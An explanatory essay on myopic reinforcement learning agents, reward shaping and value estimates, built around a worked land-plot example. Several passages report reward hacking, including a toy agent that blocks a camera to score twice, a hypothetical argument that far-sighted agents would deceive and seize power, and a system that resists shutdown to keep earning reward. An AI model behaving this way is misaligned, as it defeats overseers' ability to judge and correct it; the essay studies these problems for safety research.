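# Why paying a short-sighted agent to invest requires knowing what the investment is worth

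## Short-sighted optimizers and the investments they skip

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by reward. The agent acts on an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action, and training adjusts the agent to collect more of it. The designer chooses how far ahead the agent looks. At one extreme, a myopic agent maximizes only the reward of its next step, so it passes over any action that reduces that reward, however much the action would bring later. Some AI safety researchers see this as an advantage, because an agent that ignores later rewards has no reward-based reason to set up anything harmful for later. A designer who also wants the later benefit can try rewarding the agent immediately for the far-sighted action, but then someone has to judge what that action is worth.

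### States, values and a plot of land

The situation an agent is in is its state. In each state it has some actions to choose from, and an action yields a reward (a single number, possibly negative) and leads to a next state. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, defines the return as the sum of the rewards from some moment on, each shrunk by a power of the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1:

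G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 90% of the same reward now, and a reward two steps away for 81%. The discount factor also works like the chance of surviving each step. An agent with γ = 0.9 behaves as if each step had a 10% chance of being its last, which gives it an expected lifetime of about ten steps. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and Murphy calls that agent "completely myopic". He illustrates this with a corridor of three cells that has a reward of 1 at one end. At γ = 0 only the final step into the goal has any value, so an agent in the middle cell has no reason to walk either way. At γ = 0.9 the value shrinks with distance from the goal, so the agent takes the shortest route.

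Two quantities describe the long run. The optimal value V\*(s) is the largest return that an agent can expect from state s. The action value Q\*(s,a) is the return from taking action a in state s, good or bad, and acting optimally from then on. Bellman's equations tie them together (where chance decides the next state s′, V\*(s′) becomes an average):

Q\*(s,a) = R(s,a) + γV\*(s′)

V\*(s) = the largest Q\*(s,a) over the available actions

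The advantage of an action is Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s). It is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other, and its magnitude is the value lost by taking that action once and acting optimally afterward.

Suppose an agent manages a plot of land that is either Bare or Built. On a Bare plot, the agent can Take what grows there or Build. On a Built plot, it can Take a larger yield or Demolish. The designer's discount factor is 0.9.

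| State | Action | Reward now | Next state | Q\* | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Take | +2 | Bare | 41.6 | −2.4 |
| Bare | Build | −1 | Built | 44 | 0 |
| Built | Take | +5 | Built | 50 | 0 |
| Built | Demolish | 0 | Bare | 39.6 | −10.4 |

An agent that stays in Built and takes at every step collects 5 + 0.9 × 5 + 0.81 × 5 + …, so V\*(Built) = 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. From Bare, building gives −1 and leads one step later to a state worth 50, so Q\*(Bare, Build) = −1 + 0.9 × 50 = 44. Taking once and then building gives 2 + 0.9 × 44 = 41.6. Building immediately is better, so V\*(Bare) = 44.

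A myopic agent considers only the "reward now" column. In Bare, it compares 2 with −1 and takes. This leaves it in Bare, where it faces the same comparison again, so it never builds. Each delay lowers its return by only 2.4, but an agent that delays forever gets a return of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 instead of 44. In Built, the same agent compares 5 with 0 and takes, which is the optimal action. Its short-sightedness hurts it only when it has to invest to reach the better state. An investment is an action that gives less reward now than an alternative but more in total later. Build is an investment, but Demolish isn't, because nothing later makes up for the reward it gives up now.

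An agent with its own discount factor g, which need not match the designer's, builds unaided only if g is above 0.5. Building and then taking forever returns −1 + 5g/(1 − g), while taking forever from Bare returns 2/(1 − g). The first exceeds the second when 6g > 3, and at exactly g = 0.5 both plans are worth 4. This threshold is fairly low, but it rises with the immediate loss from building. If that loss were 10 instead of 1, the agent would need g above 0.8. At g = 0 it skips any investment, however small the immediate loss or large the later reward.

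The designer can also leave the agent alone and change the reward. A payment added to the immediate reward of an action, to make an agent choose it, is a subsidy. Anything above 3 on Build is enough here, since −1 + 3 matches the 2 from taking. (Reward designers have a well-studied form of added payment, potential-based reward shaping, which pays for changes in a score attached to states.)

### Why anyone would want a short-sighted AI

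A designer might make an AI short-sighted on purpose, even if myopia throws away more than half the value of a plot of land, because the reward is usually only a stand-in for what the designer wants. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on combining short-sighted training with an overseer's far-sighted judgment, defines reward hacking as getting high reward in a way the designer "would not want if they understood".

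*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests current language models on text versions of classic safety tasks. With no training on the tasks, the models scored well on the reward they could observe and worse on a hidden safety objective, and training on the observed reward widened the gap. For coding agents, *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the gap between success on the proxy task and success on the real one grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. These are steps of work on a problem, not the horizon over which training assigns credit, but the result suggests that longer runs leave more room for hacking.

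The usual remedy is patching, which means noticing the bad behavior and changing the reward. This requires an overseer (the person or system that judges the agent's actions during training) who can tell that the behavior is bad. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that overseers will remain able to do this, and cite Move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later saw that it was brilliant. Their mistake did no harm because Go has an exact rule for who won. With a rougher reward, an overseer may be unable to tell whether a strategy that no human understands is brilliant or merely exploits a flaw in the reward.

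Some hacks need only a single step. A chatbot that tells users what they want to hear earns its high rating with one reply, and so does a coding agent that hard-codes the expected test outputs. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. In a toy example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera watching the hole ends the episode when a box drops in. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in both boxes and score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a reproduction of that experiment, notes that each step of such a strategy can look harmless by itself.

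Blocking the camera, like Build, is an investment that brings no reward now but leads to reward later, so a myopic agent skips both.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this. They define an agent as having a control incentive over a variable if it could do better by controlling that variable directly. An agent under ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits an action with the rewards that follow it, has control incentives over all later states and rewards. A myopic agent has them only within the current step. These still cover the current reward and whoever gives it, so the agent can gain by misleading its judge at that step. Myopia therefore doesn't protect against single-step hacking, though the hope is that overseers will find single-step hacks easier to catch.

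How much an agent values later reward matters more as systems become more capable. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an agent that foresees a chance to seize its own reward mechanism, and give itself the maximum reward at every step from then on, has a reason today to preserve itself, gather power and deceive. It might behave well for years as a tactic. This argument comes from reasoning about incentives, not from observing any system. Every part of it assumes that the agent gives later reward some weight now, so an agent that gave it none would not have this motive.

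A horizon of a few steps gives a weaker form of the same protection. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) considers an agent that plans N steps ahead and so never starts a plan in which it "invests to create new capabilities" that pay off only after those N steps. Overseers then have less to foresee when they interpret its actions, and a mistake in how the reward function values far-off events has no immediate safety implications. In the plot of land example, the protection is gone by three steps. Without discounting, building and taking tie at 4 over two steps, but over three steps building wins by 9 to 6, so the agent builds. Sabotage that paid off as quickly would become attractive at the same horizon.

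### Short-sighted training does not imply short-sighted thinking

All of this concerns the incentives that training creates. Farquhar and colleagues state that removing the incentive for multi-step hacking does not guarantee that an agent never does it, since a model may have picked up dispositions elsewhere. Myopic training is therefore distinct from myopic cognition. Myopic training credits each action only with its immediate reward, while a trained system with myopic cognition does not consider the future when it chooses.

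Myopic training does not necessarily produce myopic cognition, because thinking ahead can improve performance on the immediate task. The essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives an example from chess. A model that has to predict a good player's next move does better if it works out how the opponent will respond several moves on, even though only the next move counts towards its score.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives direct evidence of something like this. Researchers looked inside the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku while it completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model produces one word at a time, but they found the concept "rabbit" active before it had begun the second line. They had expected it to improvise until the last word and then find a rhyme. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line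 ending in "habit". When they injected "green", the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

Next-word training is not fully myopic, though. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, point out that the usual training procedure adjusts the computation at each position partly to improve predictions of later tokens (words or word fragments). A model could therefore learn to do work at one position that helps only at later ones, which they call pre-caching. To measure it, they trained myopic comparison models without that influence. On an artificial task built to require advance work, the ordinary model's error was 0.016 in one setting and the myopic model's was 0.97, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. On natural language, however, small models such as GPT-2 did little pre-caching, and most of the computation that helped with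 later tokens was already useful for the current one. Pre-caching was no longer negligible in the larger Pythia 2.8B.

The later paper *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) also finds that planning increases with model size, across Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Models that plan internally represent a coming word such as "accountant", and this representation causes them to write "an" rather than "a" before it. When writing couplets, the models often settled on a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. These models are small by current standards, so the results are better evidence that planning increases with size than of how much the largest systems plan.

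An agent that can think ahead still won't build on the Bare plot if it maximizes only the next reward. Even if it correctly works out that Built is worth 50, it takes the immediate reward of 2, because it doesn't count the 50 when choosing. Foresight can change what such an agent does only by affecting its next reward.

A subsidy above 3 on Build gets the agent to build, and a subsidy above 5 on Demolish gets it to tear the building down again. If the designer subsidizes the wrong action, the agent will take it anyway. The designer can work out from the immediate rewards how large each subsidy must be, but not that Build deserves one and Demolish does not. For that, somebody has to know that building is worth more than not building in Bare (44 against 41.6), and that keeping the building is worth more than demolishing it in Built (50 against 39.6). Those values depend on everything that happens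 afterwards, which the agent ignores.

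## The reward that makes a short-sighted agent act well in the long run

A myopic agent chooses the action with the highest immediate reward, but to act well in the long run it must choose the one with the highest action value. By Bellman's equation, an action's value is its immediate reward plus γV\*(s′), the discounted value of the state it leads to. If the designer adds this discounted value to the immediate reward, the agent's reward for each action equals the action value. On the Bare plot, taking then gives a reward of 2 + 0.9 × 44 = 41.6 and building gives −1 + 0.9 × 50 = 44, so the agent builds. On the Built plot, taking gives 50 and demolishing gives 39.6, so the agent keeps the building.

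The same payment works in any problem of this type. Suppose the agent starts in state s₀ and always picks the action with the highest score. Its first choice has the largest action value, so V\*(s₀) = r₀ + γV\*(s₁), where r₀ is the original reward without the payment. Its second choice does the same from s₁, which gives V\*(s₀) = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V\*(s₂). After n steps the last term is γⁿV\*(sₙ), which shrinks toward zero as n grows. The other terms add up to the agent's return, so an agent that considers only its current step still collects V\*(s₀), the most that any agent could collect.

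Farquhar and colleagues prove this result for MONA, in which an overseer judges how much an action helps later on and immediately gives the agent extra reward for it. They call this extra reward approval. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. If approval equals the discounted value of the next state under an optimal policy, an agent that maximizes its current reward plus approval follows an optimal policy. They describe this as an "existence proof". It shows that the method can succeed with good enough feedback, but it doesn't show that any overseer could give such feedback.

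They also consider approval based on the returns that an expert would get, where the expert need not be optimal, and prove that the agent does at least as well as the expert. On the plot of land, even a poor expert's returns are enough to make the agent build. An expert who always takes and never builds gets 20 starting from Bare and 50 starting from Built. If the designer adds 0.9 times the expert's return from the resulting plot to a myopic agent's immediate reward, taking on the Bare plot scores 20 and building scores 44, so the agent builds.

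### Turning the payment into an advantage

The designer can subtract V\*(s), the value of the current state, from every payment. This doesn't change a myopic agent's choices, because the subtraction is the same for every action available in a state. The payment is now γV\*(s′) − V\*(s), and adding it to the immediate reward gives the advantage, Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s).

| State | Action | Reward now | Payment | Total |
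|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Take | +2 | −4.4 | −2.4 |
| Bare | Build | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Built | Take | +5 | −5 | 0 |
| Built | Demolish | 0 | −10.4 | −10.4 |

A subsidy on Build alone has to exceed 3, but here a payment of 1 for building is enough. This is because taking on the Bare plot now costs the agent 4.4, which makes the gap between the two payments 5.4.

Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this total is zero for an optimal action and negative for any other. This helps a designer who has misjudged how far ahead the agent looks. An agent with any discount factor below 1 can get a return of at most zero, because no action earns more than zero, and it gets zero only by acting optimally at every step. The larger reward γV\*(s′) is correct for a myopic agent, but an agent that adds up its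 rewards over time may prefer to stay wherever the rewards are high.

### What the reward has to contain

The designer might hope for some other reward that makes a myopic agent act well without containing the solution. Suppose that under a reward R′ the best-paid action is optimal in every state, however the agent breaks ties. Pick a state, look up R′ for each available action and choose the highest. By assumption, that action is optimal. Doing this in every state produces an optimal policy, and the procedure never adds up later rewards or works out where an action leads. Anyone who has R′ as a table of states and actions therefore already has a solution to the long-run problem. (If R′ also depends on the next state, the reader has to average over the places an action might lead, but only one step ahead.)

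So a designer can't easily avoid planning. Any method that turned the original rewards into R′ with little computation would also be a way to plan with little computation.

The reward only has to specify the best action in each state. If the designer discards the original reward, the new one can give 1 for building on the Bare plot and for taking on the Built plot, and 0 for the other two actions. This reward encodes two yes-or-no facts, one for each state. In a problem with a thousand states and four actions in each, only one of them optimal, the reward has to specify one of 4¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, which takes 2,000 bits.

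Such a reward need not show how bad a mistake is. The table of ones and zeros would be the same if demolishing lost 0.01 instead of 10.4. The table alone isn't enough to recover the values 44 and 50, or to tell which of two bad actions is worse. The advantage does show how much worse one action is than another, which is more than a myopic agent needs.

A subsidy added to the original reward can contain less information than a complete replacement, because the original reward already leads the short-sighted agent to act optimally in some states. On the Built plot, for example, the designer can set the subsidy to zero, but still has to know that taking is optimal there.

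This argument shows that the reward must contain information about which actions are best, but it doesn't establish how the designer got that information. The designer might have computed the best actions or copied them from an expert.

### Why shaping can change a myopic agent's behavior

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced payments of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) as potential-based reward shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The potential Φ gives every state a score, and the agent receives the discounted score of the state it enters minus the score of the state it leaves. They wanted to guide agents through tasks in which reward is rare without changing what counts as good behavior, and they proved that for any Φ, the task with the added payments has the same optimal policies as the original. They also suggested using V\* as the potential when the designer knows it,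 according to the review in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024). That choice gives the payment in the table above.

The proof takes one step. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides that share the paper's title, subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of Bellman's equation and rearranges:

Q\*(s,a) − Φ(s) = R(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ × the largest [Q\*(s′,a′) − Φ(s′)] over the next actions a′

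This is Bellman's equation for the shaped task, with Q\* − Φ in place of Q\*. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking stays the same. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) carefully states the converse, that among payments attached to transitions, only this form preserves the optimal policies in every possible environment, apart from rescaling or shifting the reward itself.

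In the table, shaping turns an agent that always takes into one that builds. This is consistent with the theorem that shaping never changes which policy is optimal, because the theorem compares two tasks with the same discount factor and assumes that the payment uses that factor too. A myopic agent's own factor is 0, so shaping that used it would pay 0 × Φ(s′) − Φ(s), or −Φ(s). On the Bare plot, with V\* as the potential, taking would score 2 − 44 = −42 and building −1 − 44 = −45. The agent would still take, as the theorem requires.

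The payment in the table uses the designer's factor of 0.9 instead. For an agent with its own discount factor g, it splits into two parts:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = [gΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − g)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is ordinary shaping for that agent, so it doesn't change the agent's behavior. Any change comes from (γ − g)Φ(s′), which is zero for an agent as far-sighted as the designer and γΦ(s′) for a myopic one. When Φ is V\*, this term equals the future value that the designer cares about and the agent ignores, so the designer has to supply it.

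*Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) builds a training method around this term. The method lowers the agent's discount factor from γ to λγ, with λ between 0 and 1, and adds (1 − λ)γ times an estimate of the next state's value to the reward. At λ = 1 the agent faces the original task, and at λ = 0 it is fully myopic. If the estimate is V\*, the best policy is the same for every λ. With λ = 0.5 on the plot of land, building scores −1, plus 22.5 from the designer and 22.5 from the future value the agent still counts, for the same total of 44.

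They note that ordinary shaping wastes a good estimate. An agent with V\* as its potential could act myopically and still be optimal, but an algorithm that keeps the original discount factor still works out long-run consequences. In one test, a simulated robot arm lost 1 point at every step until it reached a target. A standard algorithm struggled with or without shaping. With a shorter horizon and an added reward based on distance to the target, it learned to perform optimally much faster. On another task, though, the best setting kept the agent's discount factor at about 95% of the original, and the method lengthens the horizon during training. These results support supplying some foresight from outside, but the agents were far from myopic.

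In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) prove that there is always a substitute reward that makes a short-horizon planner optimal on the original task, and then train a system to learn it. In their continuous control tasks, the learned reward led agents that planned over short horizons to better long-run returns.

For an ordinary learner, the potential works as a first guess. Many algorithms keep an estimate of each action's value and correct it after every step. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that a learner with shaping payments makes the same corrections as one without payments whose initial estimates are higher by Φ(s), as long as both have the same experiences. Under almost all of the usual rules for choosing actions, the two also behave identically. With enough experience, the learner overrides a bad guess, so a bad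 potential only slows it down. This equivalence also requires the learner and the payment to use the same discount factor. If the learner is myopic and the payment uses the designer's γ, the two learners' accumulated corrections end up differing by γΦ(s′). Further experience does not remove this difference, so a myopic learner keeps acting on a bad potential.

Even a perfect potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko trained agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid with V\* as the potential. Agents whose estimates all started at 0 learned quickly, while those that started at 1 or −1 had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps.

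### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

Instead of using potentials, the designer could give the agent a bonus of 12 each time it builds. A myopic agent then behaves perfectly, because on the Bare plot it compares 11 for building with 2 for taking, and on the Built plot it still compares 5 with 0.

An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 instead repeatedly builds and demolishes, collecting 11 on every second step, for a return of 11/(1 − 0.81), or about 57.9. Building once and taking from then on returns only 11 + 45 = 56. At this discount factor, the loop has the higher return whenever the bonus exceeds about 11.56. Under the original rewards alone, the loop returns about −5.3, much worse than the 20 from never building.

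For a bonus B and an agent's discount factor g, the loop earns the agent more than keeping the building when B − 1 > 5(1 + g)/g. At B = 12, this requires g above 5/6. If B is 11 or less, it never happens for g below 1. Any bonus above 3 and up to 11 is therefore safe in this example, however far ahead the agent looks. But to find the upper limit, the designer must know what the agent would earn by keeping the building.

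Researchers ran into such loops early on. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 trained a simulated bicycle rider and rewarded it for driving toward a goal without penalizing it for driving away. The rider rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. Forbes and colleagues recount another case from the 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. Ng and colleagues traced such failures to extra rewards that did not come from a potential.

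*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes, in comparing milestone bonuses with shaping, that giving a bonus only once prevents the loop but can still change what the agent prefers. For example, a single bonus of 11 for demolishing would make a far-sighted agent knock the building down once and rebuild it, since the detour loses only 10.4 in reward. Bonuses that repeat at every step can make an agent put off finishing its task.

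A potential Φ can give the same reward of 12 for building without creating a loop. If Φ is 0 for Bare and 13.33 for Built, entering Built gives a reward of 0.9 × 13.33 = 12.

| State | Action | Bonus for building | Payment from the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Take | 0 | 0 |
| Bare | Build | +12 | +12 |
| Built | Take | 0 | −1.33 |
| Built | Demolish | 0 | −13.33 |

Demolishing now carries a penalty of 13.33, which, discounted by one step at γ = 0.9, exactly cancels the 12 that the agent gained by building. Keeping the building also cancels the 12, because the discounted penalties of 1.33 on every later step add up to 12. An agent with the designer's discount factor gains nothing from the added rewards whatever it does, so it acts on the original rewards. A myopic agent considers only the immediate 12, and builds. Once it has built, it compares 3.67 for taking with −13.33 for demolishing,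 and keeps the building.

Over any T steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because every score in between is added once and subtracted once. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives a short proof. If the task never ends and the scores are bounded, the first term goes to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Single steps around a loop can still give a positive reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* points out, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

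If the task does end, the agent could build on the last step and keep the 12. Forbes and colleagues describe the usual correction, which sets the potential to zero in whatever state the task ends. Building on the last step then earns nothing, and an agent that ends on a Built plot has to give back what it received.

This makes the totals correct, but a myopic agent looks only at its next reward. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* analyzes a grid with lava in it, where the potential is minus the distance to the goal, as a fraction of the distance at the start. Halfway there, the best step forward earns a reward of 0.12. A step into the lava earns 0.5, because dying ends the task and moves the potential from −0.5 to 0. Over a whole episode, the discounted rewards from the potential add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so they give an agent with the right discount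 factor no reason to prefer the lava. A myopic agent steps in because 0.5 is more than 0.12, unless the task has its own penalty for lava that outweighs the difference. The invariance theorem holds for this potential, but the potential is useless for steering a myopic agent. With V\* as the potential, the reward for stepping into the lava would be minus the whole value of the state the agent was in.

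### When value counts as reward

People who design rewards often pay for being in a promising state, and don't charge for leaving it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study what happens when a far-sighted agent optimizes such a reward. They say that a reward conflates reward and value if, apart from rescaling and shifting, it equals

(1 − β)r + βV\*

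for some β above 0 and up to 1, where r is the true reward and β is the degree of conflation. They judge an agent by its average reward per step over an unlimited time, without discounting. V\* here measures how much more an agent can collect in total from one state than from another.

The example has three states. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave rarely succeeds. When it does, it reaches the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. There it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M and sends it back to the common state. The best policy always tries to move on. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average reward of −1.

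Suppose M is 20 and each attempt to leave the common state succeeds 1% of the time. A full round takes 102 steps on average and brings a reward of 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the common state's value is set at 0, the instrumental goal is worth about 18.6 and the terminal goal about 19.8. These values are close because the instrumental goal is only one step from the terminal goal. A β of just over 6% is then enough to trap the agent, because staying at the instrumental goal gives slightly more reward per step than completing rounds. The agent ends up with the worst possible average reward.

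Marklund and colleagues prove the general version. For any minimum degree of conflation, however slight, if M is large enough and the wait in the common state is long enough, every policy that is best under the conflated reward gets a true average of −1.

The same values would steer a short-sighted agent correctly. If the designer rewards it with the value of the state it enters, it moves on from the instrumental goal, because moving on gives 19.8 and staying gives 18.6. It tries to leave the common state, because a 1% chance of 18.6 is better than nothing. But a far-sighted agent given the same rewards stays at the instrumental goal, where it gets 18.6 at every step instead of an average of about 0.4 from going around. Shaping also avoids this problem, because an agent that stays put doesn't change its score and so gets no reward.

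Reward and value can be conflated without anyone deciding to reward the agent for value. A common way to build a reward is to show people pairs of short clips of behavior, ask which they prefer and fit a reward that would explain their choices. Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. The standard fitting method assumes that people care only about rewards inside the clip, which implies that they are indifferent between two clips in which the robot finds nothing. But people are likely to prefer the clip in which the robot gets closer to the treasure. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose in this way and each clip covers a single step, then with unlimited data the method learns V\* plus a constant and treats it as the reward.

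Marklund and colleagues point to a likely case in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. Earlier researchers had trained an agent on a reward learned from human judgments, and it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high while the agent climbed, which fits the explanation. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition to be too strict for real learned rewards. They also describe a hypothetical AI system that earns reward for each step it takes toward being shut down, and so stays on to keep earning it.

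In theory, using the advantage as the reward would avoid the problem, since staying at the instrumental goal has a negative advantage. But Marklund and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which agents did poorly when they maximized a learned reward that only approximated the advantage.

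## How accurate the designer's estimate must be

A designer needs V\* to reward a myopic agent with the exact advantage of each action, but a much rougher estimate is often enough to make the agent act well. Suppose the designer adds 0.9Φ(s′) to the reward, where Φ is an estimate of V\*. On the Bare plot, building then scores −1 + 0.9Φ(Built) and taking scores 2 + 0.9Φ(Bare), so the agent builds if Φ(Built) − Φ(Bare) is more than 3/0.9, or about 3.33. The true difference is 50 − 44 = 6. A designer who thinks the building adds only 3.5 to the plot's value underestimates the difference by more than 40%, but the agent still acts optimally. Overestimating the difference does no harm here, since it only gives the agent more reason to build and to keep the building.

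### Getting the order right

In practice the designer is more likely to be unsure of a fact that the values depend on, such as the yield y of a Built plot. Building and then taking forever returns −1 + 9y, and never building returns 20, so building is better only if y is above about 2.33.

With a flat subsidy of 3.5 on Build, the agent compares 2.5 with 2 and builds, whatever y is. If y is 5, the designer gains 24. If y is 1, the building yields less than the bare ground did, but the agent keeps it because it gets 1 now for keeping it and 0 for demolishing it. The agent's return is then 8 instead of 20.

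For this one investment, then, the designer only needs to know whether the yield is above 2.33. Estimating it at 3 when it is really 5 doesn't affect the decision. Estimating it at 2.5 when it is really 2.2 does lead to a mistake, but the loss is small, with a return of 18.8 instead of 20.

The designer's estimate must be more accurate when the agent can choose between investments. Suppose the building again yields 5 per step, and the agent could instead plant an orchard, for an immediate reward of −4 and a later yield of z per step. The orchard is better if −4 + 9z is more than the building's 44, which means z above 5.33. If z is 5.5 and the designer estimates 5.3, the payments favor the building, and the agent gets 1.5 less than it would have from the orchard. The designer could be certain that both investments are far better than doing nothing and still pay for the wrong one. With ten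 possible investments, the designer has to identify the best one in every state where the agent faces the choice. The order of the other nine matters only if the best one is sometimes unavailable or the agent sometimes fails to choose it.

Ranking the states correctly is not enough to rank the actions correctly. Cheng and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every state's estimate changes nothing, which is narrower than their remark that only the relative ordering of states matters. Estimates of 0 for Bare and 3 for Built put the two states in the right order, yet the agent keeps taking, because 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is less than the immediate difference of 3. When outcomes depend on chance, the sizes of the estimates matter even if the immediate rewards are equal. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 10, and another has a 20% chance of leading to a state worth 100 and otherwise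 leads to one worth 0. The gamble is better, with an expected value of 20 against 10 before discounting. If the designer estimates the states worth 0, 10 and 100 at 0, 10 and 40, their order is right, but the gamble's estimated value is only 8, less than the 10 for the other action.

The payment for a good action can even be negative. Müller and Kudenko show that when scores are positive and vary continuously, shaping always penalizes some small improvements. At γ = 0.9, the agent loses reward for any improvement smaller than a ninth of its current score. If the designer scores Bare at 44 and Built at 48, the payment for building is 0.9 × 48 − 44 = −0.8. This could discourage an ordinary learner that hasn't yet tried the alternatives. A trained myopic agent still builds, because it gets −1.8 for building and −2.4 for taking.

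Müller and Kudenko suggest shifting all the scores by a constant to correct the signs, but the score of a state where the task ends must stay at zero. They warn that the shift can wrongly draw the agent toward or away from ending the task. An estimate that is uniformly too low has the same effect. Suppose the agent could also sell the Bare plot for 40, which ends the task. Selling is worse than building, which is worth 44. But if the designer undervalues both plots by 10, building scores −1 + 0.9 × 40 = 35, and the agent sells.

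### A limit on the damage

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, tighten an earlier result by Dimitri Bertsekas that limits how much a wrong estimate can cost in any task of this type. If the estimate is within ε of V\* in every state, an agent that always picks the action with the highest immediate reward plus discounted estimate loses at most

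2γε/(1 − γ)

compared with an optimal agent. That is 18ε at γ = 0.9 and 198ε at γ = 0.99.

The proof starts with the state where the agent's loss, L, is largest. The best action there is a, but the agent picks b. For b to score at least as high as a, the designer must have overvalued what follows b, undervalued what follows a, or both. Each error is at most ε and concerns the next state, so it is discounted by γ. The true value of b is therefore at most 2γε below that of a. From the next state on, the agent loses at most L, also discounted by γ. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, which rearranges to the bound L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

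The division by 1 − γ is there because the agent can repeat its mistake at every step. Singh and Yee describe the worst case as a loss of about twice the estimation error per step.

The plot of land shows that the bound can be exact or far off. Without the option to sell, adding the same constant to both estimates has no effect, so the errors can be split evenly between the two estimates. For example, an estimated difference of 4 can be expressed as estimates of 45 and 49, each off by 1.

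| Estimated difference | ε | Bound on the loss | Actual loss from Bare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 18 | 0 |
| 3.3 | 1.35 | 24.3 | 24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 27 | 24 |
| 0 | 3 | 54 | 24 |

Just below the threshold of 3.33, the bound is almost exactly right. The agent fails to build at every step, and each failure loses 2.4, for a total of 2.4/(1 − 0.9) = 24. Just above the threshold, the loss is zero.

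*Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018) constructs a task in which the agent chooses wrongly in every state. The states form two rows, one with no penalty and one with a penalty of 1 per step, and the agent can move to either row at each step. The true future penalties are 0 in the first row and 1 in the second. If the designer estimates them at slightly above 0.5 and slightly below 0.5 respectively, the agent moves to the penalized row every time. At γ = 0.9 this adds 9 to its total discounted penalty, about 18 times the estimation error of 0.5. So nobody can lower the bound without assuming more about the task.

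The designer also can't calculate ε without knowing V\*. Singh and Yee mention a substitute, which involves recomputing each state's estimate with one application of Bellman's equation. If δ is the largest change in any state, ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). With estimates of 45 and 49, the recomputed values are 43.1 and 49.1, so δ is 1.9 and the designer can conclude that ε is at most 19, though it is actually 1. A designer who knows enough about the task to run this check in every state could also do planning, by repeating the recomputation with the new values each time until the estimates settled at V\*.

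A small loss in this sense can still be a serious failure. Singh and Yee give the example of an agent whose only aim is to reach a goal. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is 50 steps away is worth about 0.005 now, so an agent that never reaches the goal loses almost nothing by this measure.

### When one action is clearly best

People who train agents often find that performance is near its best while the value estimates are still poor. Farahmand's *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to the gap between the values of the best action and the alternative. As long as the error in each action's value is less than half the gap, the agent still picks the best action, and more accuracy doesn't change its choice. On the Bare plot the gap is 2.4, so errors of up to 1.2 don't affect the choice. Estimates of the next state's value are multiplied by 0.9, so they can be off by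 up to 1.33, which is where the loss in the table jumps. On the Built plot the gap is 10.4, so the designer can be off by more than 5.

If the gap is tiny, a small error can reverse the choice, but the wrong choice then loses little value. The worst case occurs when, in state after state, the gap is only just small enough for the designer's error to reverse the choice. The general bound covers this case, but few real tasks are likely to have such gaps in every state.

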